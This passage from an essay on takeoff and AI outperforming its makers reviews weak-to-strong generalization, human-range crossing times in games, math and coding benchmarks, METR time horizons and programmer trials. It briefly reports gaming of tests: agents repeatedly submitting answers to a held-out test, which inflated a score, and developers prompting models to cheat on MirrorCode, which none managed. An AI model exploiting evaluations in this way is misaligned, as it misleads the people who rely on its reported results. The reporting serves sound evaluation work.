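The students could do this because they had already learned a great deal in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled data. Burns and colleagues explain that the teacher only has to bring out abilities the student already has, not give it new ones. This makes the result less relevant to takeoff points than it first appears, because the student gained most of its ability in pre-training, where the weak teacher played no part.

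They also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of error. When the researchers introduced the errors at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the errors followed a pattern the student could easily learn, it learned them too and hardly improved on its teacher. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's answer to the text of every question. The student then recovered only 0.2 per cent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 per cent on the original tasks.

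That result is worrying for models that learn from people. The students in the main experiments had no prior training in imitating small models, and the larger students were less likely to repeat their teachers' mistakes. But future models will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes.

### Results since 2023

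Recent work has made the importance of pre-training clearer. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 471 versions of two models, saved at successive points in pre-training, and trained each on labels from a weaker teacher. The earliest versions did worse than the teacher. Later versions did better than the teacher, but scores eventually levelled off with further pre-training.

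Their mathematical model of the process gives a reason for the levelling off. The bound on the student's final error contains the term 2φ²/μ², where φ is the size of the teacher's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the right answer. More training on the same teacher's labels does not reduce this term, but halving the bias cuts it to a quarter. The model greatly simplifies pre-training, but its prediction matches the results from the real models.

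Developers can also try to remove the teacher's errors before training the student. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether each of the teacher's answers was right. They kept only the answers the network rated most reliable. On general-knowledge questions, a student of 7 billion parameters scored 65.1 per cent without further training, 69.3 after training on a random selection of its teacher's answers, and 73.7 after training on the filtered ones. Training on the same number of correct answers gave 73.8. A student the same size as its teacher also improved, from 43.1 to 50.5 per cent, so the student does not have to be bigger than its teacher.

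They then formed a chain in which each student became the teacher of the next. On chess puzzles, the first teacher solved 6.9 per cent and the final student solved 48.2 per cent. The same final student solved only 40.0 per cent when trained on an equal number of official solutions instead. The weak teacher did not produce the strong student by itself, because every student in the chain was a larger pre-trained model than its teacher, and people had made all of these models beforehand. The filter also needed correct answers for its own training. In the chess experiment, most of the advantage over ordinary training came from which puzzles the filter selected, since replacing the teacher's moves on those puzzles with the official ones made little difference.

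Researchers have also had AI agents look for better ways to train the student. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on one set of chat data and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent in five days, though this figure is probably inflated because the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but a second method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

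### Errors that all the teachers share

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows exactly which of a teacher's errors a student picks up, for a simple class of learners. The teacher's error has a part that the student can represent, with average square p, and a part that it cannot, with average square q, so the teacher's squared error is p + q. The student copies the first part and filters out the second, so its squared error is p + A, where A is the error it would make even with correct labels. The student therefore beats the teacher when q is greater than A.

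The most accurate teacher is not always the best one to learn from. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's squared error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Li and Cai also mention 2025 experiments by Goel and colleagues, in which a student's gains depended both on its teacher's accuracy and on how well the teacher's strengths complemented the student's.

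Having several teachers helps only with the errors on which they differ. Suppose three teachers estimate a quantity as 12, 13 and 14, and the true value is 10. A student could infer from the spread that each teacher may be wrong by about 1, but not that all of them are too high, because they could have given the same answers if the true value were 13. In general, each answer is the truth plus that teacher's error, so raising the truth by any amount and lowering every error by the same amount leaves the answers unchanged. A student therefore cannot detect an error that all the teachers make from their answers alone, however many it studies.

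Some correct answers from another source can solve this problem. Li and Cai show that the number of correct answers needed to choose among teachers depends on what the teachers' answers leave unresolved, rather than on the size of the student. A checker can also supply the missing information. In chess, for example, the result of a game does not depend on what the players believe about good moves.

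Imitation can thus make a model better than every individual it learned from, but this doesn't show that the model is better than the group. A thousand weak players could also beat their best member by voting on each move, and a university can answer legal and cryptographic questions by sending them to the right departments. A model that does these things by itself is cheaper and faster than the group, so it may beat the group in practice. To know more than the group, it has to get information from elsewhere or draw conclusions the group has not drawn, which was the hardest task in the experiments of Abreu and colleagues. A model that had learned only from astronomers before Copernicus might have corrected their arithmetic errors and combined their best tables, but a majority vote would still have put the Earth at the centre.

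## How much room there is above human ability, and how fast machines crossed the human range

A maker can build something better than itself only if something better is possible. Better-than-human play is clearly possible in chess and Go, but nobody can point to an example of greater-than-human general intelligence. A sceptic could therefore accept that search and learning work well and still think that people are already close to the best any system can be.

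### Whether people are near the top

Chalmers thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of possible intelligence, because the space of possible computations is so vast. McDermott doubted that machines could go far beyond people, but he agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible. People may be close to that minimum, because if evolution raised intelligence gradually, the first species able to build a civilization probably had barely enough intelligence to do it.

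McDermott also pointed out that a series of improvements can approach a limit if each is smaller than the last by a constant factor, as in the earlier example where the machines' scores approached 200. Chalmers replied that he defines every step in his argument as at least a certain size, which rules out such a series. This answers the mathematical point, but machines might not be able to keep taking steps of that size. Even if the gains shrink, the limit may be far above the human level. In that example, a first gain of 1,000 instead of 10 would raise the limit from 200 to 10,100.

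Chalmers also argued that even if no way of thinking is much better than the human one, machines could still be faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would work about 158 million times as fast as the project. He thought it would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, if not mice. But the Manhattan Project also had to enrich uranium and run reactors, and faster thinking would not have sped up those processes as much.

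Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who also commented on Chalmers's article, distinguished an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence. If everything in a world sped up equally, its inhabitants might not notice. Chalmers expected some processes to stay at their old speed, which would reveal the change. He agreed with Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and suggested separating faster running from better algorithms, then stipulating which of them counts as intelligence.

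Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper bound, and it does on a measure he and Legg had proposed. The measure adds up the reward an agent would earn in every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones. Since the reward in each environment has a maximum, the total does too, and an idealized agent called AIXI reaches it. But nobody can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computation. Knowing that a maximum exists also doesn't tell us how close people are to it.

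Another possible ceiling comes from computational complexity, which is how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If each extra item in a problem doubles the time needed, a machine a million times as fast as a person could handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. McDermott thought such limits counted against an intelligence explosion, though he later accepted the reply that a machine could vastly outperform people without overcoming those limits.

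The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives several reasons why these limits matter less than they seem to. An approximate answer is often good enough. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. One machine can also be thousands of times faster than another, even if the work grows just as steeply for both. Some of the supposed limits depend on unproven conjectures that may be false, as the exponential time hypothesis turned out to be in October 2026. Chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, yet machines have overtaken people at both.

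Physics limits how efficient a brain can be, but this is also a weak limit on ability. In the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, one participant estimated that the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second require at least 0.1 to 1 watt. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so by this estimate a perfectly efficient brain could do at most 20 to 200 times as much with the same power. But machines can use more power than a brain, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much as five million brains.

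### Tasks with a ceiling and tasks without one

In some tasks, people may be near the highest possible level. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team "weakly solved" English draughts, or checkers, by finding a way to play from the starting position that guarantees at least a draw. No player can do better against a perfect opponent. But a program could still get better at beating players who make mistakes, as the research group AI Impacts notes in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020).

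Perfect play must exist in chess too, but nobody has found it, and people are clearly far below it. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in 2014. The best program in July 2020 had a rating of 3558. If the two ratings are comparable, that program would score about 98 per cent against Carlsen at his best.

A test's ceiling is different because it depends on which questions its makers included. Once a model answers them all correctly, its score cannot rise, however much the model improves.

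### How long five crossings took

In October 2020, AI Impacts published estimates of how long machines had taken to cross the human range in five tasks. The human range is the span from a beginner to the best human performer. For each task, the researchers chose one standard for beginners and one for the best performers, then looked for the date when a machine first met each.

| Task | Machines reached beginner level | Machines reached top level | Years | Standard for top level |
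|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Highest human rating |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | Best player |
| English draughts | Between about 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | Over 33 | Drawing with the champion |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | High professional level |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | One trained person |

The starting dates for the board games are uncertain. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts a 1957 program at about 800, roughly a beginner's rating. The researchers could not find Moravec's source for this figure. The end date is more certain. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any person had achieved by 2020. Using Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the end date would make the crossing 40 years,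 but winning one match does not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

Early Go programs did not play in tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had to make informed guesses about their strength. The crossing could have taken anything from 30 to 49 years, with the upper figure running from the first program in 1968 to 2017. She chose 2017 as the end date partly because of a calculation from two of that year's results. In May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and in October a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, odds of about 8 to 1. Even if the May version had only an 11 per cent chance of winning a game against Ke, or odds of about 1 to 8, multiplying the odds, as chess ratings do, would give the newer version an even chance against him.

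Some standards for the top level are also stricter than others. In draughts, Chinook became champion in 1994 without beating Marion Tinsley, who withdrew after six draws because he had pancreatic cancer. In StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a leading professional five games to none in December 2018. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts this as high professional level, not the level of the best human. A later version could beat 99.8 per cent of players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agreed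 but found a fair comparison harder than it looks.

The three-year figure for images depends on very few people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes its lower standard from five people, the researchers and some friends, who got between 11 and 26 per cent of the pictures wrong, with a median of 19 per cent. The upper standard is one person who practised on a few hundred pictures and then got 5.1 per cent wrong. The best machine's error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010, 15.3 per cent in 2012 and 4.5 per cent in 2015. Using the weakest of the five people as the lower standard would move the start back to 2011 at the earliest, so the crossing would still be short. But nobody spends a lifetime learning to sort pictures into a thousand categories. A person who did might have been much better than the upper standard, in which case machines would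 have taken longer to catch up.

### FrontierMath and what a test score measures

Machines have improved much faster on some recent tests than they did when crossing the human range in chess. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers specialists already know. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 per cent, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a slightly revised set, rounded to 98 in OpenAI's publication *GPT-6 Astra*.

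OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. That access does not seem to explain the results, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55 per cent of the others, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

Scores rose from 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months, but that rise was not a crossing of the human range. Beginners would score zero, and so would many people with mathematics degrees. The top of the scale doesn't represent the best mathematician either, because the problems come from many specialist fields. Even an outstanding mathematician might fail most of them, though a large enough team of specialists might solve them all. A model that scored 5 per cent may therefore already have been better at this test than most mathematicians.

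Scores can also rise quickly because the problems on a test are similar in difficulty. Suppose a beginner's mathematical ability is 10 on some scale, the best mathematician's is 100, and every problem on a test requires an ability between 90 and 95. A model that improves from 89 to 96 will go from solving none of the problems to solving all of them, although it has crossed less than a tenth of the human range. Its earlier improvement from 10 to 89 would not have changed its score from zero. A fair comparison with chess would need tests that cover the whole range, and scores from people at every level.

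### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky has long argued that the human range is very narrow. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he wrote that in everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he thought relevant to AI, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, and the scale continues far above them.

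If AI moves steadily along this second scale, it may spend a long time below the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) gives an example in which AI reaches the level of a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander had found this convincing, partly because of Go. In September 2015 no computer had beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. He changed his mind after seeing that those six months covered only the last part of the human range, and that computers had taken decades to get from beginner to professional level.

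The crossing times are strong evidence that machines pass through the human range slowly in at least some tasks, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. AI Impacts acknowledges in *The range of human intelligence* that most of its examples are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently, for instance because training affects it less.

The human range also looks wider on some measures than on others. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. But when the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people in many capacities, including running, he often found that they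 differed by a factor of only two or three.

These results are compatible. Suppose finishing a piece of research requires six skills, and output is proportional to each of them. Someone who is only 1.5 times as good as a colleague at every skill will produce about 11 times as much (1.5⁶). A narrow range of abilities can therefore produce a wide range of output, and machines have to match the output.

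Yudkowsky also points to the similarity of human brains, which suggests that the step from an ordinary mind to Einstein's requires little engineering. AI Impacts gives a reason to doubt this. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people will differ in ability whether or not brains are easy to improve. Similarly, a machine is easier to make worse by breaking a random part than to make better by adding one. A brain-dead person's brain may have almost the same structure as a healthy one, but an engineer who could build the first couldn't necessarily build the second easily.

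Comparisons with animals are also inconclusive, because which gap between species is larger depends on the scale, just as the proportionality thesis does. Alexander used the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans score three times as high as chimpanzees, so the first gap is larger as a ratio. But the second is larger as a difference, at 5 points compared with 2.

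Language models may be a better test of the claim than board games because they can do many kinds of work. If GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already above the village idiot overall, OpenAI's models took about three and a half years to get from there to proving the local smoothing conjecture, which no mathematician had managed to prove. That is far faster than machines crossed the human range in chess, but much slower than overnight. Proofs can also be checked reliably, and in open-ended research the best models still haven't caught up with experts. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligences can be ranked along a single line. A system that is above Einstein at some tasks and below an average person at others has no single place on Yudkowsky's scale.

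### Why some crossings are slow

Uneven ability may explain why machines take so long to cross the human range on some tasks. In 2017, Alexander thought that self-driving cars had better reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road, so their average driving ability fell between that of the worst and best human drivers. A machine like this can stay within the human range for years while its weakest abilities improve, even if each of them crosses that range quickly. Alexander was still surprised that the average ended up in the human range so often.

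Part of the answer may be that people compare themselves with machines only when the contest is close. A reader of Slate Star Codex made this point in reply to Alexander, noting that nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets. Electronic computers were far better than people at arithmetic almost from the start, so a list that included arithmetic would show a crossing time near zero for it. Tasks where machines cross the human range quickly tend to be missing from the record because nobody has time to organize a tournament.

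How fast machines cross the human range also depends on how fast computing power grows. In several tasks, including chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains, according to a *Summary* of Thorstad's argument against the singularity hypothesis. If each doubling adds the same number of rating points, developers can cross the range faster by doubling more often or by finding better algorithms. The experiment *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared old and new versions of Stockfish and attributed 30 to 50 per cent of a decade's progress in chess to faster hardware and the rest to better programs.

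With a new method, a single machine can cross the range of human ability much faster than the field as a whole did. AlphaZero began by playing chess at random and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, so it must have crossed the human range in less time than that. But people had to work on computer chess, computer hardware and machine learning for about 60 years before they could run that training. The time needed to find a method matters at least as much as the time needed to run it when estimating how fast one generation of machines could build the next.

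### Whether progress slows at the human level

After chess programs passed the best human, they kept improving about as fast, on average, as they had before. If people were near a natural limit, the programs should have improved more slowly as they approached the human level and hardly at all beyond it. Their ratings rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year, and then by another 656 points from 2006 to 2020, or about 47 a year. The pace varied within the first period. The rating list used in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631, which implies a gain of about 31 points a year before then and 58 a year from then to 2006. Progress therefore slowed a little after machines passed the best human, but it remained faster than it had been before 1984.

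Progress in image classification slowed after 2015 and progress in draughts stopped in 2007, in both cases because the task or its scoring left little or no room for improvement. By 2015 machines classified images with an error rate of only 4.5 per cent, so their scores could not have kept rising at the earlier pace for long. In draughts, the program could already play perfectly from the starting position by 2007.

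Progress is more likely to slow near the human level for systems that learn from people than it was for chess programs, because these systems rely on human examples and grading, which become less useful as the systems catch up.

The top of the human range can also rise. AI Impacts suggests that today's best chess players have higher ratings than they would without chess programs to learn from. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argued that AI has improved human play. This effect is small compared with the lead that chess programs now have, but in a task where machines are only slightly ahead, people who learn from them could briefly catch up.

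## Whether people have built better programmers than themselves

When Chalmers suggested in 2010 that people could build systems that program better than people do, he had no working example. Systems have since beaten the world's best human competitors in programming contests. They also finish some long, precisely specified projects, probably far sooner than a professional could. But nobody has shown that they are better at the everyday work of changing a large shared codebase than the people who maintain it.

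Programming contests, long projects and everyday programming work require different abilities. A contest problem has an exact statement and usually a short solution. A long project may need thousands of lines of code that fit together, even when the programmer knows exactly what the program has to do. In everyday work, programmers also have to find out what other people want and write code that colleagues can safely change.

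### Programming contests

AtCoder, a Japanese contest website, invites 12 of the world's best programmers to its annual World Tour Finals, according to Creative Collaboration's *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025). The finals have two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants all work on one optimization problem for which no practical method finds the best possible answer, and the program with the best result wins. In the algorithm division, contestants must find exact, efficient solutions to several mathematical problems.

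The table compares AI systems with people at these finals and at two student contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC).

| Contest | AI result | Best human result | Human opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | Second place (OpenAI) | First place | 12 individuals |
| IOI 2025 | Sixth place (OpenAI) | First place | 330 individual students |
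| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 12 of 12 problems (OpenAI) | At most 11 | Student teams of three |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | First place (OpenAI) | Second place | Individual finalists |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 8,300 of 8,300 points (OpenAI) | 4,300 points | 12 individuals |
| IOI 2026 | 535.4 of 600 points (NVIDIA) | 498.27 points | Individual students |

The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours. OpenAI's model led for most of that time, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and finished about 9.5 per cent ahead, according to the scores in GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model worked without human help and under the same conditions as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). An AI agent later won a smaller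 heuristic contest on the same site. Its developer, Sakana AI, reported that it beat 804 people in four hours with an algorithm that outperformed the one the problem's setters had in mind.

In July 2026 OpenAI entered and won both divisions of the finals. The heuristic final now took two days, with a break overnight, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). The organizers had chosen a problem designed to favour people, but Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished" the human competitors. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports his guess that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score. If he is right, part of the system's advantage was speed.

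The algorithm final the next day lasted seven hours. OpenAI's system solved three of the five problems fairly easily. After two hours it had failed repeatedly at the other two, but it solved one after about three hours and the other later in the contest. No person solved that last problem or one of the three that the system had solved fairly easily.

The scoring allows a rough comparison with the finalists as a group. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. Nobody solved the 1,500-point problem or the last one, so the runner-up's 4,300 points must have come from the other three. The finished answers of all 12 finalists combined would therefore have scored the same as the runner-up's alone. The finalists might have done better by working together from the start, but they competed individually, so the contest didn't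 test that.

OpenAI's system had no internet access. It consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let the model use more computing power during the contest. The Decoder attributes this description to Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on the models at OpenAI. Minaiev said OpenAI's system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. The Decoder does not report how much computing power the system used.

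### How NVIDIA's system won

More is known about the computing behind the olympiad result. NVIDIA, a company that designs computer chips, ran its system during IOI 2026 before the problems became public, so the system could not have learned the answers in training. According to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), the system had the same two five-hour sessions and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the students, and no internet access. But it ran on up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors. The run was unofficial, and nobody from the olympiad supervised it.

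For each problem, the system wrote up to 200 programs and submitted ten that differed from one another. It then used their scores to write up to 200 more. After four such rounds, it wrote another 1,000 programs, ran them on test cases it had made up, and submitted the ten it ranked highest. In total, it wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem.

On the 2025 problems, single attempts by the same model earned 52.8 per cent of the points, or about 317 out of 600, well short of the 438.3 required for a gold medal. This comparison is unfair to the model, because students also revise their programs after seeing their scores. Still, the system that beat the best student combined a large group of attempts with a checker, so it resembled the thousand copies of one program in the earlier comparison between a machine and a team.

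The margin was also fairly small. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran a simpler version of the procedure five more times on the 2026 problems. It averaged 521.72 points, but its worst run scored 495.0, slightly below the best student's score. They describe the result as a comparison under equal limits on time and submissions, not equal resources.

The machine used more electricity than a student, but that matters less for the takeoff inequality than the fact that people built it. The systems' makers didn't need to be able to win the contests themselves, because developers can train a model on programming problems with automatic tests. OpenAI's system outscored every finalist in 2026, so probably no one who worked on it could have beaten it. People are therefore at a takeoff point for contest programming when the system is compared with one expert. The ICPC result extends this to teams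 of three, though each team had only one computer and five hours.

However, contest skill is a narrow part of programming. Dębiak said AtCoder's algorithm problems require a lot of thought but relatively little work to code. A person can be superb at them without ever having maintained a large program.

### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether a model can build a large program. The model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original on any input and see the output, and it receives documentation and some example tests. The 25 programs include tools for cryptography, data compression and biology, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*.

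A recreated program passes only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. A model that could see them all might write a program that just stores the right answers, so Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests on average. It also runs the final code on a separate system that does not contain the original, so the new program cannot call the old one. When the benchmark's developers told models to cheat, none succeeded.

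One of the programs is gotree, which has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated it in 14 hours for $251. The best recreations of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they did not count as solved under the benchmark's strict rule. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect because the remaining failure involved an unusual use of one command.

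Epoch AI estimates that a single engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which would make the model about 6 to 49 times as fast. But nobody timed an engineer, and a team could finish sooner by dividing the program's 40 commands among its members.

MirrorCode cannot show that a model writes better programs than people do, because people wrote the target program and the highest possible score is for matching it perfectly. It can show that a model reaches the same result faster or more cheaply. As with the contests, whether this is greater ability depends on how much weight speed should get.

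The largest projects were still too hard for the models that Epoch AI first tested. One attempt at one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56 per cent, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

Models may also have memorized some of the originals, which are publicly available and were probably in their training data. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorization and found that models recreated several programs without such signs and failed to recreate some with them. Memorization therefore does not explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

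A similar benchmark from Meta, ProgramBench, includes much bigger programs, such as the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. An AI agent wrote ProgramBench's tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* introduces a revised set of 50 tasks with more safeguards against duplicate tests, unfair tasks and cheating. These problems matter for any benchmark of this kind because a program that passes an incomplete set of tests may still behave differently from the original.

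### Improving on experts' code

A test from late 2026 did allow models to do better than people. In each of its 100 tasks, the model started with a working scientific program and had up to 12 hours to edit or replace it. It could try its changes on development data, but separate hidden tests determined the final score. The model won a task if its program scored higher than an expert's solution.

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 won 86 of the 100 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol won 81. GLM-5.3 won 67 and Grok 4.7 won 61. Opus 5.5 beat the expert by more than five points on 72 tasks, so most of its wins were not close.

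Each model attempted each task only once, so some wins may have been lucky, but luck is a poor explanation for the overall result. A model with an even chance of winning each task, independently of the other tasks, would win 86 or more of 100 less than once in a trillion times.

The test compared the model's work with one finished solution per task. An expert who knew about the contest might have improved that solution, especially with another 12 hours and the same development data. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can improve on what an expert produced, but weaker evidence that it would beat an expert who was trying to win. It also did not compare the model with a team.

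*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) compared a language model with code that researchers had written for their own use. The model received the programs and data behind 4,452 economics articles. For 496 of them, or about 11 per cent, it made a calculation run more than ten times as fast without losing accuracy.

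That is a large gain, but the original code is a low standard for judging programming ability. Economists usually want a correct answer and have little reason to rewrite a program that takes an hour to run once. Professional programmers might have found many of the same improvements if they had been hired to look for them.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's programming ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

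To calculate it, METR first pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose that h is 12 hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 3-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 48-hour one.

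The table shows some of METR's published values. METR has since revised some of them after adding tasks and correcting a mistake in its method.

| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

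AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.5. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives those for o3 and Opus 4.6, as well as 2 seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Growth has recently been faster than the rate in that title, since an increase from 2 to 12 hours in ten months is about one doubling every four months.

Another ten months at that pace would have taken the time horizon to about 72 hours by December 2026, or nearly two working weeks. METR could not confirm this with its existing tasks, because only 31 of the 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) took people eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and Newsroom America describes their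 results as showing continued exponential growth in some abilities.

A long time horizon alone does not mean that a model is better than a person. METR averages the times of people who completed the task, while the model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. But some professionals also fail, and METR leaves their attempts out of the average. Kinniment and colleagues often could not find experts who did better than the best models, which is more direct evidence that the models are superior, though again only to individuals.

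The professionals are also new to each task. They average about five years of relevant experience, but they receive only the instructions that the model receives. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new employees or freelancers and acknowledges that someone who already knows the project would probably need less time. A model's time horizon would be shorter if it were measured against that person.

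### Trials with working programmers

In July 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR reported the best-known controlled trial of AI in everyday programming. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source programs, whose code is public and maintained by many people. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, which they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

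That result is out of date as a measure of AI, because the developers used models from early 2025, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In February 2026, METR published results from another trial, which it had begun later in 2025. Developers from the original trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but the uncertainty ranges for both figures included no effect.

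METR thought that even these figures might be too low, because many developers did not submit tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time needed for five and make no difference to the others. If the developer submits only the second group, the trial will find no benefit from AI, although it would save 25 per cent of the time across all ten tasks.

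METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries a design that avoids this problem. Everyone works on the same task with AI, but METR randomly assigns them different models. In a pilot, participants had eight hours of their own active time to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models, so it cannot show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

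These trials measure how much a tool helps a person, so they don't directly test whether a system programs better than its makers. A calculator would greatly speed up an accountant without being a better accountant, and a colleague who programs better than you might slow you down if you had to explain every task at length. Testing the takeoff inequality requires comparing a system working by itself with the people who would otherwise do the work.

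### Code that other people have to live with

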